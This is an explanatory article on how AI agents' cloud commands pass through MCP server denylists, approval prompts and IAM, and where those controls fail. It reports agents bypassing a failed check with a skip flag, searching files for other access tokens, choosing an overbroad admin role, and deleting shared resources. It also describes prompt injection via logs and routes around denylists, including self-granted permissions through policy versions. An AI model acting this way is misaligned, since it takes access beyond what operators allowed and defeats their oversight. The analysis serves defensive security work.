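# Command denylists for AI agents that call cloud APIs, and how they compare with IAM policy

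## How an AI agent's request becomes a cloud API call

A command denylist is a list of commands that a program blocks while allowing all others. Companies that build tools for AI agents have begun to place such lists between the agents and their users' cloud accounts. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Its customers manage what they rent by sending commands to, for example, start a machine, copy a file or delete a database. An AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, can send the same commands. One wrong command can erase a company's data or expose it to strangers, so people who connect an agent to a cloud account usually want to block some commands.

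A denylist in the tool is one way to restrict what an agent can do. Another is the cloud provider's permission system, identity and access management (IAM), which checks requests when they arrive at the provider, whether a person or an agent sent them. How much each can stop depends on where it sits on a command's path.

### From a sentence to an API operation

Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Cursor, that John has left the company and asks it to remove his AWS user. The assistant reaches outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The programs that offer these tools and carry out the calls are called MCP servers, and they may run on the developer's own machine or elsewhere on the internet. Under MCP's architecture, the assistant keeps the conversation and sends each server only the context it needs, so the server that receives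 the command to delete John's user does not have the developer's original request.

AWS offers two servers that can run such commands. Users install the older one themselves, while AWS hosts and manages its successor. AWS released version 1.5.0 of the older server in August 2026 but now encourages users to choose the successor. The example uses the older, self-hosted server because it has a denylist that users can fill in.

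The model only produces text, some of which is a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool is `call_aws`, and its argument is a command for the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program, such as `aws iam delete-user --user-name john`. The application puts the tool call in a short message whose method field is `tools/call` and sends it to the server. Since the July revision of the protocol, messages sent over HTTP also carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between the application and the server can filter on it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps little with a tool as general as `call_aws`, because the header is the same whether the command deletes a user or lists the storage buckets.

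The server checks that the text is a valid AWS CLI command, compares it with the lists its user has configured, and runs it if neither check blocks it. The AWS CLI then turns the command into one or more API operations, which are the individual actions a cloud service offers. AWS has low-level commands, which match an operation directly, and higher-level commands, which simplify a complicated service. For example, `aws iam delete-user` matches the operation `DeleteUser`, while `aws s3 sync` copies the contents of a whole folder or storage bucket and can trigger many operations.

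Before sending the request, the CLI signs it with the user's access key, which has a public identifier and a secret part. It writes the request in a standard form, hashes it, and joins the hash to the date, the region and the name of the service. It then derives a signing key from the secret through four successive keyed hashes, over the date, the region, the service and a fixed string, and uses that key to sign the joined text. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the signatures. A match shows that the sender holds the secret, but not whether a person or a model composed the command.

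IAM applies only at this stage. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, AWS collects the identity making the request, the operation, the resource, and context such as the IP address and time. It checks these against the account's IAM policies, which are rules on which identity may do what to which resource, and refuses any operation that no policy allows. If the check succeeds, the service carries out the deletion; otherwise, AWS returns an error. The server passes the result back to the application, where the model reads it and generates its next step. After an error, the model may report it to the developer or try another approach.

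The path through the managed server is similar, except that AWS runs the server. The server authenticates the signed request, attaches context keys (facts that an IAM policy can test, in this case that the request came through an MCP server) and forwards it to the target service, which performs the IAM check, according to AWS. AWS also records the API calls in CloudTrail, a log that people can use to find out afterwards what happened but that doesn't block any calls.

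AWS says that an agent can reach more than 15,000 API operations through the managed server, and promises to support new ones within days of their launch. The count includes harmless queries as well as deletions. A denylist blocks only the operations its author thought to include. The sample denylist in AWS's documentation for the self-hosted server has five entries, all of them deletions within IAM. If AWS adds a new destructive operation, an existing denylist will let it through. An allowlist, which names the only commands that may run, will block the new operation until somebody adds it, but it will also block harmless commands that nobody listed.

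### Four places to stop a command

Between the developer's sentence and the deletion of John's user there are four points at which the command can fail to go through.

| Checkpoint | Who controls it | Does it hold once the model attempts the command? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The model's developer, through training | No |
| The application's approval prompt | The user and the maker of the application | Only if the prompt is on and the user reads it |
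| The server's denylist | Whoever configures the server | Yes, for commands that match the list and pass through that server |
| IAM | The administrators of the cloud account; AWS enforces it | Yes, for every operation that the policies do not permit |

A model may decline to write the command, or ask which John the developer means. Training shapes this behaviour and instructions can reinforce it, but neither guarantees it, and it varies a good deal between models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks, ten times each, on several models. Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model follows as if its user had written it. With approval checks switched off, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.09% on average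 against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the agents were working in a web browser, so the figures are weak evidence of how often any of these models would delete a cloud user. Still, given the difference between models, an operator who swaps one for another probably cannot count on the same refusals.

The approval prompt comes next. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and users often turn the prompt off. Anthropic found that 62% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. If an application stores "don't ask again" approvals by tool name, a single approval for `call_aws` covers every AWS command the model writes later.

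Anthropic reports that users who leave permission prompts on approve 97% of them, which need not be careless, since most commands are safe. A better test comes from a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The true refusal rate for engineers looking after live systems may well be higher, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompt with an automatic classifier. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, still agrees that constant requests to click "OK" do not produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the classifier would have let 11% of the same commands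 through.

A server can also request input from the user, which MCP calls elicitation. The server responds to the call with a question, and the application repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Elicitation moves the choice of which commands need consent from the application to the server, but the server still depends on the application to show the question to a person.

The denylist works without a person reviewing each command. On the self-hosted AWS server, it is part of a file in the user's home directory, and the server refuses any command that matches an entry. The model isn't involved in the comparison, so nothing said in the conversation can make the server accept a matching command. However, the denylist applies only to commands that pass through that server. If the agent also has a terminal with the AWS CLI and the same credentials, commands it runs there aren't checked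 against the list.

IAM would still check that command. The account's administrators write the policies and AWS enforces them on its own machines, so the application on the developer's laptop cannot skip the check. This is why AWS, in the same documentation that explains the denylist, calls IAM permissions the "primary and most reliable security control". IAM enforces the policies reliably, but if they allow the agent's identity to delete users, IAM will let it delete John.

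### Whose permissions the agent has

An IAM identity is, for most purposes, a user or a role in the account, and credentials are the keys or tokens that prove a sender may act as that identity. In the arrangement above, the agent has no identity of its own and uses the developer's. AWS points out that authorising an agent to use the managed server grants it no additional permissions. It also removes none, unless an administrator writes a policy that does so. Without such a policy, an agent connected by a developer with full administrator rights has those rights too.

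The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. An agent that reports on storage costs can work under a read-only role. `aws iam delete-user` then fails regardless of what the model writes or what the denylist omits. AWS warns that some read operations return passwords or other credentials, so even a read-only role is not harmless. Working out which permissions a task needs is also tedious, and agents do it badly. AWS says that coding agents tend to write IAM policies far broader than necessary. In one case inside Anthropic, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says its classifier caught the mismatch.

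Security engineers combine several of these protections because they do not expect any one to be perfect. This approach, called defence in depth, works to the extent that the protections are independent, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A denylist and an IAM policy are fairly independent, because an entry missing from the denylist file on the laptop does not change the policy at AWS. The application's approval prompt and the server's consent prompt are much less independent, because both rely on the same person's attention, which may lapse after dozens of prompts in a day.

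### Where dangerous commands come from

The command `aws iam delete-user --user-name john` is the same whether the developer wanted it, the model misunderstood, or an attacker planted it. A denylist that contains the command blocks it in all three cases, even when the developer wanted the deletion. The cause matters more for protections that depend on intent and for estimating how often unwanted commands will occur.

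Some dangerous commands are mistakes. Models invent commands, but the self-hosted server runs only valid AWS CLI commands, so an invented one should fail there. Valid commands with the wrong target are a bigger problem because the server accepts them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the typical error as one of scope, where the agent mistakes a resource other people depend on for a test copy.

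Ambiguous instructions produce similar results, though the model is less at fault. In examples that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent wrote a pattern and issued a command to delete matching branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

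In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in text that the agent will read, without needing access to the cloud account. For example, if a website logs what visitors type into a form, a visitor can leave an instruction for an agent that later reads those logs to look for a fault. AWS therefore tells users not to connect the self-hosted server to logs or databases that hold raw user data. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because reading logs is one of the more obvious uses for an agent. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

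The remaining cause is harder to spot because the agent is doing its job when it removes an obstacle. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one of its examples, an agent's deploy command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. In another, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Searching for credentials does more damage on a cloud account than a single bad command, because IAM evaluates a request by the credentials that signed it. An agent that starts out under a narrow role and finds an administrator's key on the disk can continue with the administrator's permissions.

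## How the tools block a command: what their documentation shows

AWS added checks to its self-hosted server over time. In late July 2025, AWS (2025) added a consent prompt. By August the server also had a read-only mode and a short built-in list of refused commands, but AWS described no list that users could fill in themselves. By October, when AWS (2025) announced version 1.0.0, users could also configure the server to deny certain actions. Version 1.5.0 has all of these checks, but only the built-in list is active by default. Users can add their own list and turn on read-only mode and the general consent prompt.

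### Validation and the built-in list

Validation rejects commands that don't exist, but it doesn't stop harmful commands that do. `aws iam delete-user` is valid, and so is every other deletion command in the AWS CLI, so AWS overstates the protection when it claims that validation also prevents potentially harmful operations. A second tool on the server, `suggest_aws_commands`, helps the model find valid commands. It takes a description in ordinary language and returns the five most likely commands with their parameters, including commands that AWS released after the model's training ended.

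The server also checks file paths, since many AWS commands read or write files on the user's machine. By default, it rejects a command that names a path outside one working directory. Users can lift this limit or forbid local files altogether. Lifting it could weaken the denylist, which is itself a local file, because `aws s3 cp` can overwrite local files without confirmation. AWS acknowledges that even by default the server checks only the paths in the command itself, so if a permitted file refers to other files, the AWS CLI will open those too. The documentation also still carries an older warning that the server can read and write anywhere the user can, which contradicts the default setting. It is probably safer to plan as if the older warning is true.

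The built-in denylist has six commands:

| AWS service | Refused commands | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| `deploy` (CodeDeploy) | `install`, `uninstall` | Installs new versions of software on a company's machines |
| `emr` (Elastic MapReduce) | `ssh`, `sock`, `get`, `put` | Processes large amounts of data on clusters of machines |

AWS refuses them because they start subprocesses, meaning other programs on the user's machine, and these create security risks. `emr ssh`, for example, opens a remote terminal on the main machine of a cluster. Anything the agent typed into that terminal would bypass the server, which checks AWS CLI commands and nothing else. (The AWS CLI's own name for `sock` is `socks`, so the entry is probably a slip in the documentation.)

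None of the six commands on the built-in list deletes a database or a user. The list blocks commands that an agent could use to get around the server, and users decide which cloud operations are too dangerous. The list can change between releases. In August 2025 it had a seventh entry, `opsworks register`, which is not on the list for version 1.5.0. AWS documents no setting that removes an entry.

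### The user's policy file

To block deletions, users write a file called `mcp-security-policy.json` with two lists. The server never runs commands on the `denyList`, and it runs those on the `elicitList` only after the user consents.

Each entry consists of `aws`, the service name and the operation name, in lower case with hyphens, as in `aws iam delete-user`. Entries don't include parameters, so this one matches `aws iam delete-user --user-name john` and the same command for any other user. The list therefore cannot protect John's account while allowing other users to be deleted.

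The server compares strings exactly and supports no wildcards, which AWS calls a current limitation. AWS says that patterns such as `iam:delete-*` and `organizations:*` do not work in the policy file. People who know IAM are likely to make mistakes here, because a single IAM pattern can cover many related actions. To block every IAM deletion, a user has to list each command. IAM has more than twenty commands that begin with `delete-`, and the sample policy in the documentation denies five of them.

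An entry with a small mistake, such as `aws iam DeleteUser`, matches nothing. AWS's documentation doesn't describe a warning for this, but it suggests turning on debug logging to see how the server parses a command. A more direct check is to create a throwaway user and have the agent try to delete it. This check is also useful on versions older than 1.3.47, because the server could start without its policy data and then run denied commands, as AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) explains.

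### Consent prompts

The `elicitList` suits commands that an agent sometimes needs but a person should review first. AWS's sample list has five commands. Four delete resources: a stored object, a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), a database instance and a CloudFormation stack (a group of resources that AWS manages together). The fifth stops virtual machines.

A separate setting, `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT`, requires consent before every operation that is not read-only. Unlike the `elicitList`, it doesn't depend on someone identifying each dangerous command in advance. If AWS launches a new service, its delete command will trigger a prompt as long as AWS doesn't class it as read-only. The drawback is that every routine change triggers a prompt too.

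Both kinds of prompt use elicitation, so the application must support it. AWS states this requirement but doesn't say what the server does if the application lacks that support. The server could refuse the command (fail closed) or run it without asking (fail open). An operator who relies on prompts should find out which it does before connecting the agent to anything valuable.

These prompts are separate from the application's own approval prompt. AWS's installation instructions include an `autoApprove` setting, which lists the tools the application may call without asking. AWS leaves this list empty. Even if a developer adds `call_aws` to it, the server's prompts should still appear, since the server decides when to send them.

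### Read-only mode

Setting `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` to true restricts the server to an allowlist of known read-only actions. AWS documents no way to add exceptions, so an agent that needs to restart one machine cannot work in this mode. The mode suits agents that investigate faults or report on costs.

"Read-only" describes only a command's effect in the cloud. For example, `aws s3api get-object` reads an object from a storage bucket and saves it to a file on the user's machine. AWS warns that this can overwrite an existing file without a confirmation prompt.

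The documentation is unclear about which operations read-only mode allows. AWS's Service Authorization Reference gives each action an access level, such as List, Read, Write or Permissions management, and AWS defines the mode by those levels: "Only operations where the Access level column is not Write will be allowed". Taken literally, this rule allows Permissions management operations, some of which are more dangerous than an ordinary write. For example, someone who can change a storage bucket's access policy may be able to make the bucket public. AWS probably doesn't intend to allow these operations, since it also says that the mode disables all mutating operations.

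Whether the gap exists depends on which data the server checks. AWS also publishes the catalogue in machine-readable form, which gives each action four yes-or-no properties instead of one access level. `IsWrite` marks actions that modify resources, and `IsPermissionManagement` marks actions that modify permissions or credentials. AWS notes that an action can have both. Its examples of `IsWrite` actions include `CreateAccessGrant`, which gives somebody access to stored data. A server that tests `IsWrite` will refuse that action and probably many other permission changes, but one that uses the single access level will allow every action at the Permissions management level.

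AWS doesn't specify which data the server uses. An operator can test the server by asking an agent in read-only mode to change the policy of an empty bucket. Giving the agent credentials with `ReadOnlyAccess`, a ready-made IAM policy from AWS, is safer because IAM then controls access and the server's classification matters much less.

### The order of the checks

AWS lists the order of precedence as the denylist, consent, IAM permissions, and read-only mode. The checks cannot happen in that order, because the server applies read-only mode before it runs a command, while IAM evaluates the request only after the command has run and the request has reached AWS.

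A command must pass every check, so a refusal by any one of them overrides approval by the others. If a command is on both the `denyList` and the `elicitList`, the server blocks it without asking the user. If the user consents to a deletion but the agent's credentials don't permit it, IAM still blocks it. It is less clear what happens to a command on the `elicitList` when read-only mode is on. The user may have to answer a prompt about a deletion that the server then blocks, which would be confusing but harmless.

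### Two commands under the sample policy

Suppose a developer copies AWS's sample policy, leaves both modes off and connects the agent with full administrator credentials. The agent then calls `call_aws` with `aws iam delete-user --user-name john`.

1. The server parses the text, finds the service `iam`, the operation `delete-user` and one parameter, and accepts it as a valid command.
2. It finds no match in the built-in denylist.
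3. It compares `aws iam delete-user` with the user's `denyList`, where the first entry is identical, and refuses the command.

The deletion request never leaves the laptop, so John's user is not deleted, IAM does not evaluate the request, and CloudTrail does not record it. Any evidence of the attempt will be in the server's log file on the laptop. A security team that wants to see blocked attempts as well as completed actions has to collect those files. AWS explains how to forward them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service.

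Next the agent calls `call_aws` with `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders`. The command deletes a table and everything in it from DynamoDB, an AWS database service.

1. The server accepts the command as valid.
2. It finds no match in the built-in denylist, among the five entries of the `denyList` or among the five of the `elicitList`.
3. It runs the command. The AWS CLI signs the request and sends it to AWS.
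4. IAM finds that the administrator's policy permits the deletion, and DynamoDB deletes the table.

The developer never sees a prompt from the server. Either mode would have changed the outcome. The table below is based on the documented rules and assumes the application supports elicitation.

| Command | Sample policy alone | With `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT` | With `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|---|
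| `aws iam delete-user` | Server refuses | Server refuses | Server refuses |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance` | User decides, then IAM | User decides, then IAM | Server refuses, perhaps after a prompt |
| `aws dynamodb delete-table` | IAM decides | User decides, then IAM | Server refuses |
| `aws dynamodb list-tables` | IAM decides | IAM decides | IAM decides |

The sample policy requires confirmation to delete an RDS database instance but not to delete a DynamoDB table, a similar loss, because only the first operation is listed. AWS offers the policy as an illustration of the format, and a developer who uses it unchanged gets very patchy protection.

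### The IAM server and its fixed tools

Every command on the sample `denyList` acts on IAM, but the list does not appear to belong to the separate IAM MCP server from AWS Labs, the group that publishes AWS's open-source tools. AWS's July 2025 documentation for that server describes 28 fixed tools and a read-only mode, but no command denylist.

With fixed tools, the model picks a tool such as `delete_user` and supplies the user's name instead of writing a command. It cannot perform an operation through this server unless there is a tool for it. For example, the documentation includes no tool for deleting a role. The set of tools is in effect an allowlist that the server's developers wrote. Fixed tools also make filtering by tool name practical, since a gateway can distinguish `delete_user` from `list_users`.

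A single tool call can carry out several steps, though. `delete_user` has a `force` option that removes everything attached to the user before deleting the user. Through the API server, the agent would need a separate command for each step, and the sample policy would stop it when it tried to delete the access keys, if not earlier.

AWS also tells people to grant the IAM server more permissions than its documented tools use. The extra permissions include deleting roles and policies anywhere in the account. An agent that can use the same credentials in a terminal can delete them there.

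AWS says that the `--readonly` option prevents all mutating operations, but its list of blocked operations has only seven entries, among them `create_user`, `delete_user` and `attach_user_policy`. The list omits ten other tools that also make changes, including `add_user_to_group`, `attach_group_policy` and `put_user_policy`. Each of these three can give a user more permissions. The ten are also missing from the list of operations that stay available in read-only mode, so the most likely explanation is that the developers added them later and forgot to update both lists. If the server does leave them available, an agent in read-only mode could add its own user to a group of administrators. Running `add_user_to_group` in read-only mode with a spare user and an empty group would show whether the server blocks it.

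### Google's local server

Google's closest equivalent to the self-hosted AWS server is the *gcloud MCP Server* (version 0.5.3, January 2026). It runs `gcloud`, the command-line program for Google Cloud, through one general tool called `run_gcloud_command`. By default, the server refuses commands that can run arbitrary inputs or start interactive sessions, so its denylist, like AWS's, is not mainly a list of destructive commands. The reasoning is also close to AWS's, since the server doesn't check what the agent types in an interactive session.

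Users cannot override the default list, but they can add their own restrictions, which are more flexible than AWS's in a few ways. An entry can name a whole group of commands. For example, `gcloud compute instances delete` belongs to the group `compute instances`, which belongs to the group `compute`. An entry for `compute instances` covers the delete command, the stop command and any command that Google later adds to the group. It also covers `gcloud compute instances list`, a harmless command that an agent may well need. AWS matches commands exactly, so an entry blocks only the command it names, but covering a group takes many entries.

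Google also releases early versions of many commands under the labels alpha and beta, such as `gcloud beta compute instances delete`. Denying a command also denies its alpha and beta versions. Otherwise, an agent could get around a denylist entry by adding `alpha` or `beta` to the command.

The most important difference is probably that users can write their own allowlist on Google's server. The AWS policy file doesn't allow this, and the only allowlist on that server is read-only mode, whose contents AWS chooses. A team whose agent needs to read logs and restart virtual machines could permit only those commands on Google's server. On AWS's server, the team would have to permit all changes except the ones it remembered to list in the policy file, or use IAM.

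Google recommends using its permission system in any case. The server has the same permissions as the active `gcloud` account, and Google suggests having it impersonate a service account (an identity meant for programs) with a limited role. Google also warns that the server is a preview and not an officially supported product. AWS likewise supplies its self-hosted server only for development, testing and evaluation, and does not guarantee its reliability or performance.

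### Google's remote server and the forbidden commands

Google also hosts a server that runs `gcloud` commands, and commands for its BigQuery data service, in a remote sandbox. Unusually, this server presents its restrictions in the descriptions of its MCP tools, which the application normally gives to the model to explain how to use each tool. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* shows that the description of `run_gcloud_command` contains a paragraph headed "FORBIDDEN COMMANDS". The paragraph lists twelve commands or groups of commands that the agent must not execute, including `auth`, `billing`, `config` and `app deploy`, and also rules out their alpha and beta variants. The BigQuery tool forbids three more: `bq init`, `bq pyshell` and `bq shell`.

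A paragraph like this is an instruction, which the model may ignore and a prompt injection may override. If the model writes `gcloud auth` anyway, the command goes out like any other unless a program checks it against a list and refuses to run it. The instruction is still useful because a model that follows it will waste less time on commands that don't work, but it belongs with the model's own refusals rather than the server's denylist.

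The description's wording doesn't show which rules are enforced and which are only advice. It says that the model "MUST" put an equals sign between a flag and its value, and that it must limit the number of log entries it requests, because long requests can time out. Google may enforce some of these rules in software and leave others to the model.

There is some evidence that the server enforces its list. In the user guide, Google Cloud says the server "doesn't support" certain commands, for security reasons and because some make no sense there. Its examples include `gcloud iam service-accounts`, which the tool description never mentions. A model given only the description isn't told to avoid that command, so if the command is unsupported, something other than the model must be blocking it. This is not conclusive, because one of the two pages may be out of date. The guide describes no refusal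 mechanism or error message, and Google reserves the right to change the list of `gcloud` commands without notice.

Even a fully enforced list would leave most destructive commands available. Google Cloud warns in the tool description that the tool can create, update or delete resources, and gives deleting a virtual machine as an example. The BigQuery tool's description gives the model a command for removing a dataset, including the `-f` flag that skips the usual confirmation. The flag is understandable because nobody is at the remote sandbox to confirm the deletion. But it means that a person has to object earlier, at the application's approval prompt, or IAM has to refuse the request.

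Anyone with access to the server can test whether it enforces the list by calling the tool directly, without a model, and sending a harmless forbidden command such as `gcloud info`. If the server rejects the command as unsupported, it enforces the block. If it returns information about the installation, the list is only an instruction to the model, at least for that command.

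## What a list of command names cannot catch

A server that enforces its denylist perfectly still compares only names, and a dangerous action can have an unlisted name, several names, or the same name as a harmless one. The gaps fall into seven classes, all of which follow from the design of AWS's self-hosted server. The design shows which commands would get through, but not how often an agent would write them. The examples assume that the agent's credentials permit the operation.

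### Commands that nobody listed

The simplest gap is a dangerous command that the list's author forgot or never knew about. AWS's sample `denyList` gives an idea of its size, since all five entries are IAM deletions. In its Service Authorization Reference, AWS lists 23 IAM operations whose names begin with "Delete", and a separate list in AWS's API documentation gives the same total. The sample therefore covers 5 of 23, or about 22%. It blocks the deletion of users, roles, groups, policies and access keys, and leaves out the other 18:

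| What the agent could delete | Operations missing from the sample list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to sign in | `DeleteLoginProfile`, `DeleteOpenIDConnectProvider`, `DeleteSAMLProvider` | 3 |
| Keys, certificates and devices | `DeleteSSHPublicKey`, `DeleteServerCertificate`, `DeleteServiceSpecificCredential`, `DeleteSigningCertificate`, `DeleteVirtualMFADevice` | 5 |
| Permissions and limits | `DeleteGroupPolicy`, `DeleteRolePolicy`, `DeleteUserPolicy`, `DeletePolicyVersion`, `DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary`, `DeleteUserPermissionsBoundary`, `DeleteAccountPasswordPolicy` | 7 |
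| Other | `DeleteAccountAlias`, `DeleteInstanceProfile`, `DeleteServiceLinkedRole` | 3 |

Some of the missing operations are at least as serious as the five on the list. Many companies let their staff sign in to AWS through a SAML provider, which connects the account to the company's own login system. Deleting the provider could lock out everyone who signs in that way, whereas `delete-user` removes one person. `DeleteUserPermissionsBoundary` removes the cap on what a user may do, which can leave the user with more permissions than before.

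Operations that don't delete anything can also be risky. About a hundred IAM operations make changes, and attaching an administrator policy to the wrong user may do more harm than deleting a user.

A careful user could add the 18 missing entries in a few minutes, but would then have to maintain the list. AWS refers to an "ever-growing list of services and actions". The self-hosted server supports every command in the latest AWS CLI, and AWS's setup instructions specify the latest version of the server. New commands can therefore become available without any action by the user, while the policy file stays the same. The server's suggestion tool may offer the model a new command before the list's author knows it exists.

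A company could generate the list automatically, since AWS publishes its operations in machine-readable files. A script could fetch these files every night and write an entry for each operation that changes something. It would also have to convert each operation name to the correct command name. `DeleteUser` is easy to convert to `delete-user`, but `DeleteOpenIDConnectProvider` is harder because it becomes `delete-open-id-connect-provider`. An entry with the wrong name would not match any command.

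The script would also miss any operation that its source omits. The API documentation for IAM includes six operations that are missing from the reference's table, four of which turn organisation-wide security features on or off. Even a complete list of API operations leaves out commands that exist only in the AWS CLI.

### The same effect under another name

One such command is `aws s3 rm`. The AWS CLI has two groups of commands for S3, Amazon's storage service. `aws s3` holds the high-level commands and `aws s3api` the low-level ones (Linuxize, *aws s3 Commands*). Both groups can delete an object, which is S3's term for a stored file.

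The sample policy puts `aws s3api delete-object` on the `elicitList`, so an agent that runs it triggers a prompt. But `aws s3 rm` isn't on the list, so an agent can use it to delete the same file without a prompt.

The unlisted command is also the more powerful of the two. According to AWS documentation, it can delete a single object or, with a recursive option, everything in a bucket. Under the sample policy, the agent therefore needs consent to delete one object with the listed command but can use the unlisted one to empty the bucket without asking.

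A user who notices this and adds `aws s3 rm` to the list would still miss `aws s3api delete-objects`, which AWS says can delete many objects in a single request. Its name differs from the listed `delete-object` by one letter, so exact matching does not catch it.

An agent can bypass the list unintentionally. Models write the commands they have seen most often, which for everyday file work are probably the high-level `aws s3` commands. IAM doesn't have this problem with names, because AWS requires the user to have permission for the operations that a high-level command performs.

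Two commands can also do similar harm without being equivalent. Suppose the agent picks the wrong John, one who still works at the company. The sample list blocks `aws iam delete-user`, but it lets the agent use `delete-login-profile` to delete his password, `update-access-key` to deactivate his access keys, and `remove-user-from-group` to remove any permissions he had through the group.

After those three commands, John's user still exists, but he may be unable to do anything with it. An administrator can fix this more easily than a deletion. But an agent whose first command fails could well try these three next, since they are ordinary steps in removing a former employee's access.

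### Effects that another service produces

Some commands cause harm by instructing a cloud service to act later. For example, an S3 lifecycle rule can make S3 delete objects once they reach a certain age. Companies use these rules to delete old logs, and AWS also recommends them as a way to empty a bucket.

The command `aws s3api put-bucket-lifecycle-configuration` can set a rule that makes S3 delete files once they reach a certain age. The command's name doesn't contain the word "delete", and S3 carries out the deletions itself, so no deletion command passes through the MCP server. If an agent means to clear one folder of logs but applies the rule to the whole bucket, S3 will also delete the company's other files as they reach the age limit. This may happen after the agent has finished and the developer has closed the conversation, though the delay gives somebody a chance to notice the rule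 and remove it.

A denylist can include the lifecycle command, but it would then also block sensible lifecycle rules. In other cases there is no command to list. A user can pass an IAM role to a service, which then acts with the role's permissions. If an agent passes a powerful role to a virtual machine, the software on that machine can do things that the agent's own credentials don't allow.

The `PassRole` permission controls who can hand a role to an AWS service. AWS classes it as a permission-only action, meaning no API operation has that name. AWS checks the permission during other operations, such as `AddRoleToInstanceProfile`, which makes a role available to virtual machines. An IAM policy can deny `PassRole`, but a denylist entry for `aws iam pass-role` would do nothing because that command doesn't exist. The list's author would have to find every operation that hands over a role,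 and could miss some.

### Arguments and settings

The command `aws rds delete-db-instance` deletes the database identified in one of its arguments. The policy file stores only the command's name, so the same entry covers deleting last week's test copy and deleting the customer database. The denylist has to block both or permit both. Moving the entry to the `elicitList` leaves the decision to a person, who has to read the database's name and know what it contains.

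An argument can also determine whether a deletion is reversible. S3 buckets can keep old versions of their objects. When this feature is on, according to AWS's *delete-object*, a deletion without a version ID only adds a marker on top of the earlier versions. If the command includes a version ID, S3 permanently deletes that version. When the feature is off, a deletion without a version ID is permanent too. The harm therefore depends on both the arguments and the state of the bucket, which is not included in the command.

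A server that checked arguments could do better, for instance by refusing to delete any database whose name begins with `prod-`. This works only if the company names its databases consistently, and an agent is likely to make mistakes about which database is the test copy. The check would also have to open local files, because the AWS CLI can read arguments from a file when the command contains a `file://` prefix.

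The command may not specify the account either. The self-hosted server uses the credentials profile named in its configuration. If the configuration names none, the server follows a standard search order, and AWS tells users with several profiles to make sure the right one takes priority. On a laptop with profiles for a test account and a production account, the same command with the same arguments could run in either account. The command can also omit the region, in which case the server uses a default.

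### Reads that return secrets

People who write denylists tend to focus on commands that change things, so they may miss `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value`, which returns a stored secret, often a database password. Read-only mode is also likely to permit this command because it changes nothing.

AWS warns that credentials obtained in this way could work outside the server. An agent with a database password can connect to the database and delete its contents in the database's own language. That deletion isn't an AWS CLI command or an AWS API request, so neither the denylist nor IAM applies to it. Even if the agent does nothing further, the password is now in the conversation and possibly in the application's logs.

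A command's name is a poor guide to whether it returns sensitive data. According to AWS, `aws iam get-login-profile` returns a user's name and the date their password was created, though its name suggests it might reveal the password itself. Someone who chose denylist entries by name could easily block this command and miss one that returns a credential.

The tags on aws.permissions.cloud, an independent reference site, would be a better starting point for a denylist because they mark actions whose responses could contain credentials. The site separately tags actions that return data from AWS's data stores, which are much harder to deal with. If a developer once saved a password in a configuration file in S3, `aws s3 cp` will fetch that file just as it fetches a product photograph. Blocking the command would stop the agent from using it to copy any files.

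### Harm from several harmless steps

The server checks each command separately, and the policy format doesn't let a rule refer to earlier commands. This matters for IAM managed policies, which can have several versions, with only the default version in force. `aws iam create-policy-version` adds a version but normally leaves the old one in force. `aws iam set-default-policy-version` changes which version is in force, and an administrator may use it to undo a bad edit.

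Together, the two commands can replace everything a policy permits. If the policy governs the agent's own credentials, the agent could give itself more permissions. The sample policy lists neither command.

Someone who knows about this combination can add both commands to the denylist, but there are many others that nobody has considered. About a hundred IAM operations change something, which makes roughly 10,000 ordered pairs (100 × 99). The 15,000 operations that AWS's managed server offers make about 225 million pairs, before counting sequences of three or more. Nearly all of these pairs are harmless or pointless, but nobody can review them all to find the exceptions.

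A harmful sequence may also involve more than one server. An agent could read a customer table through the AWS server and then send it to a stranger through an email server. Both reading the table and sending email may be part of its job. The AWS server has no information about the email, and the email server may have none about where the text came from.

### Calls that never reach the server

A terminal with the AWS CLI is the most obvious way around the denylist, but an agent has others. It can write a short program that uses an AWS software development kit (SDK), a library for calling AWS from code. It can also use Terraform, which reads a description of the desired cloud resources from text files and changes the account to match. If the agent removes a database from those files and somebody applies the change, Terraform will normally delete the database. The MCP server receives nothing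 to check, because Terraform calls AWS directly.

These routes are open because the self-hosted server usually shares its credentials with the user's other programs. By default, the server looks for credentials in the same order as boto3, the AWS SDK for Python, so a Python script on the same laptop will normally find the same ones. AWS also offers the server in a Docker container, which limits what the server can reach on the machine. But the sample command gives the container access to the user's `.aws` folder, which stays on the laptop, so the agent's terminal can still use the credentials.

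The list can't block a call that the server never receives, so closing this gap requires moving the credentials off the laptop. AWS documents a way to run the server on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosting service for agents and their tools. If the credentials are kept there and the agent has no other AWS credentials on the laptop, it has to go through the server. The agent can still bypass the server if it obtains a usable key elsewhere, for instance through a read command that returns one.

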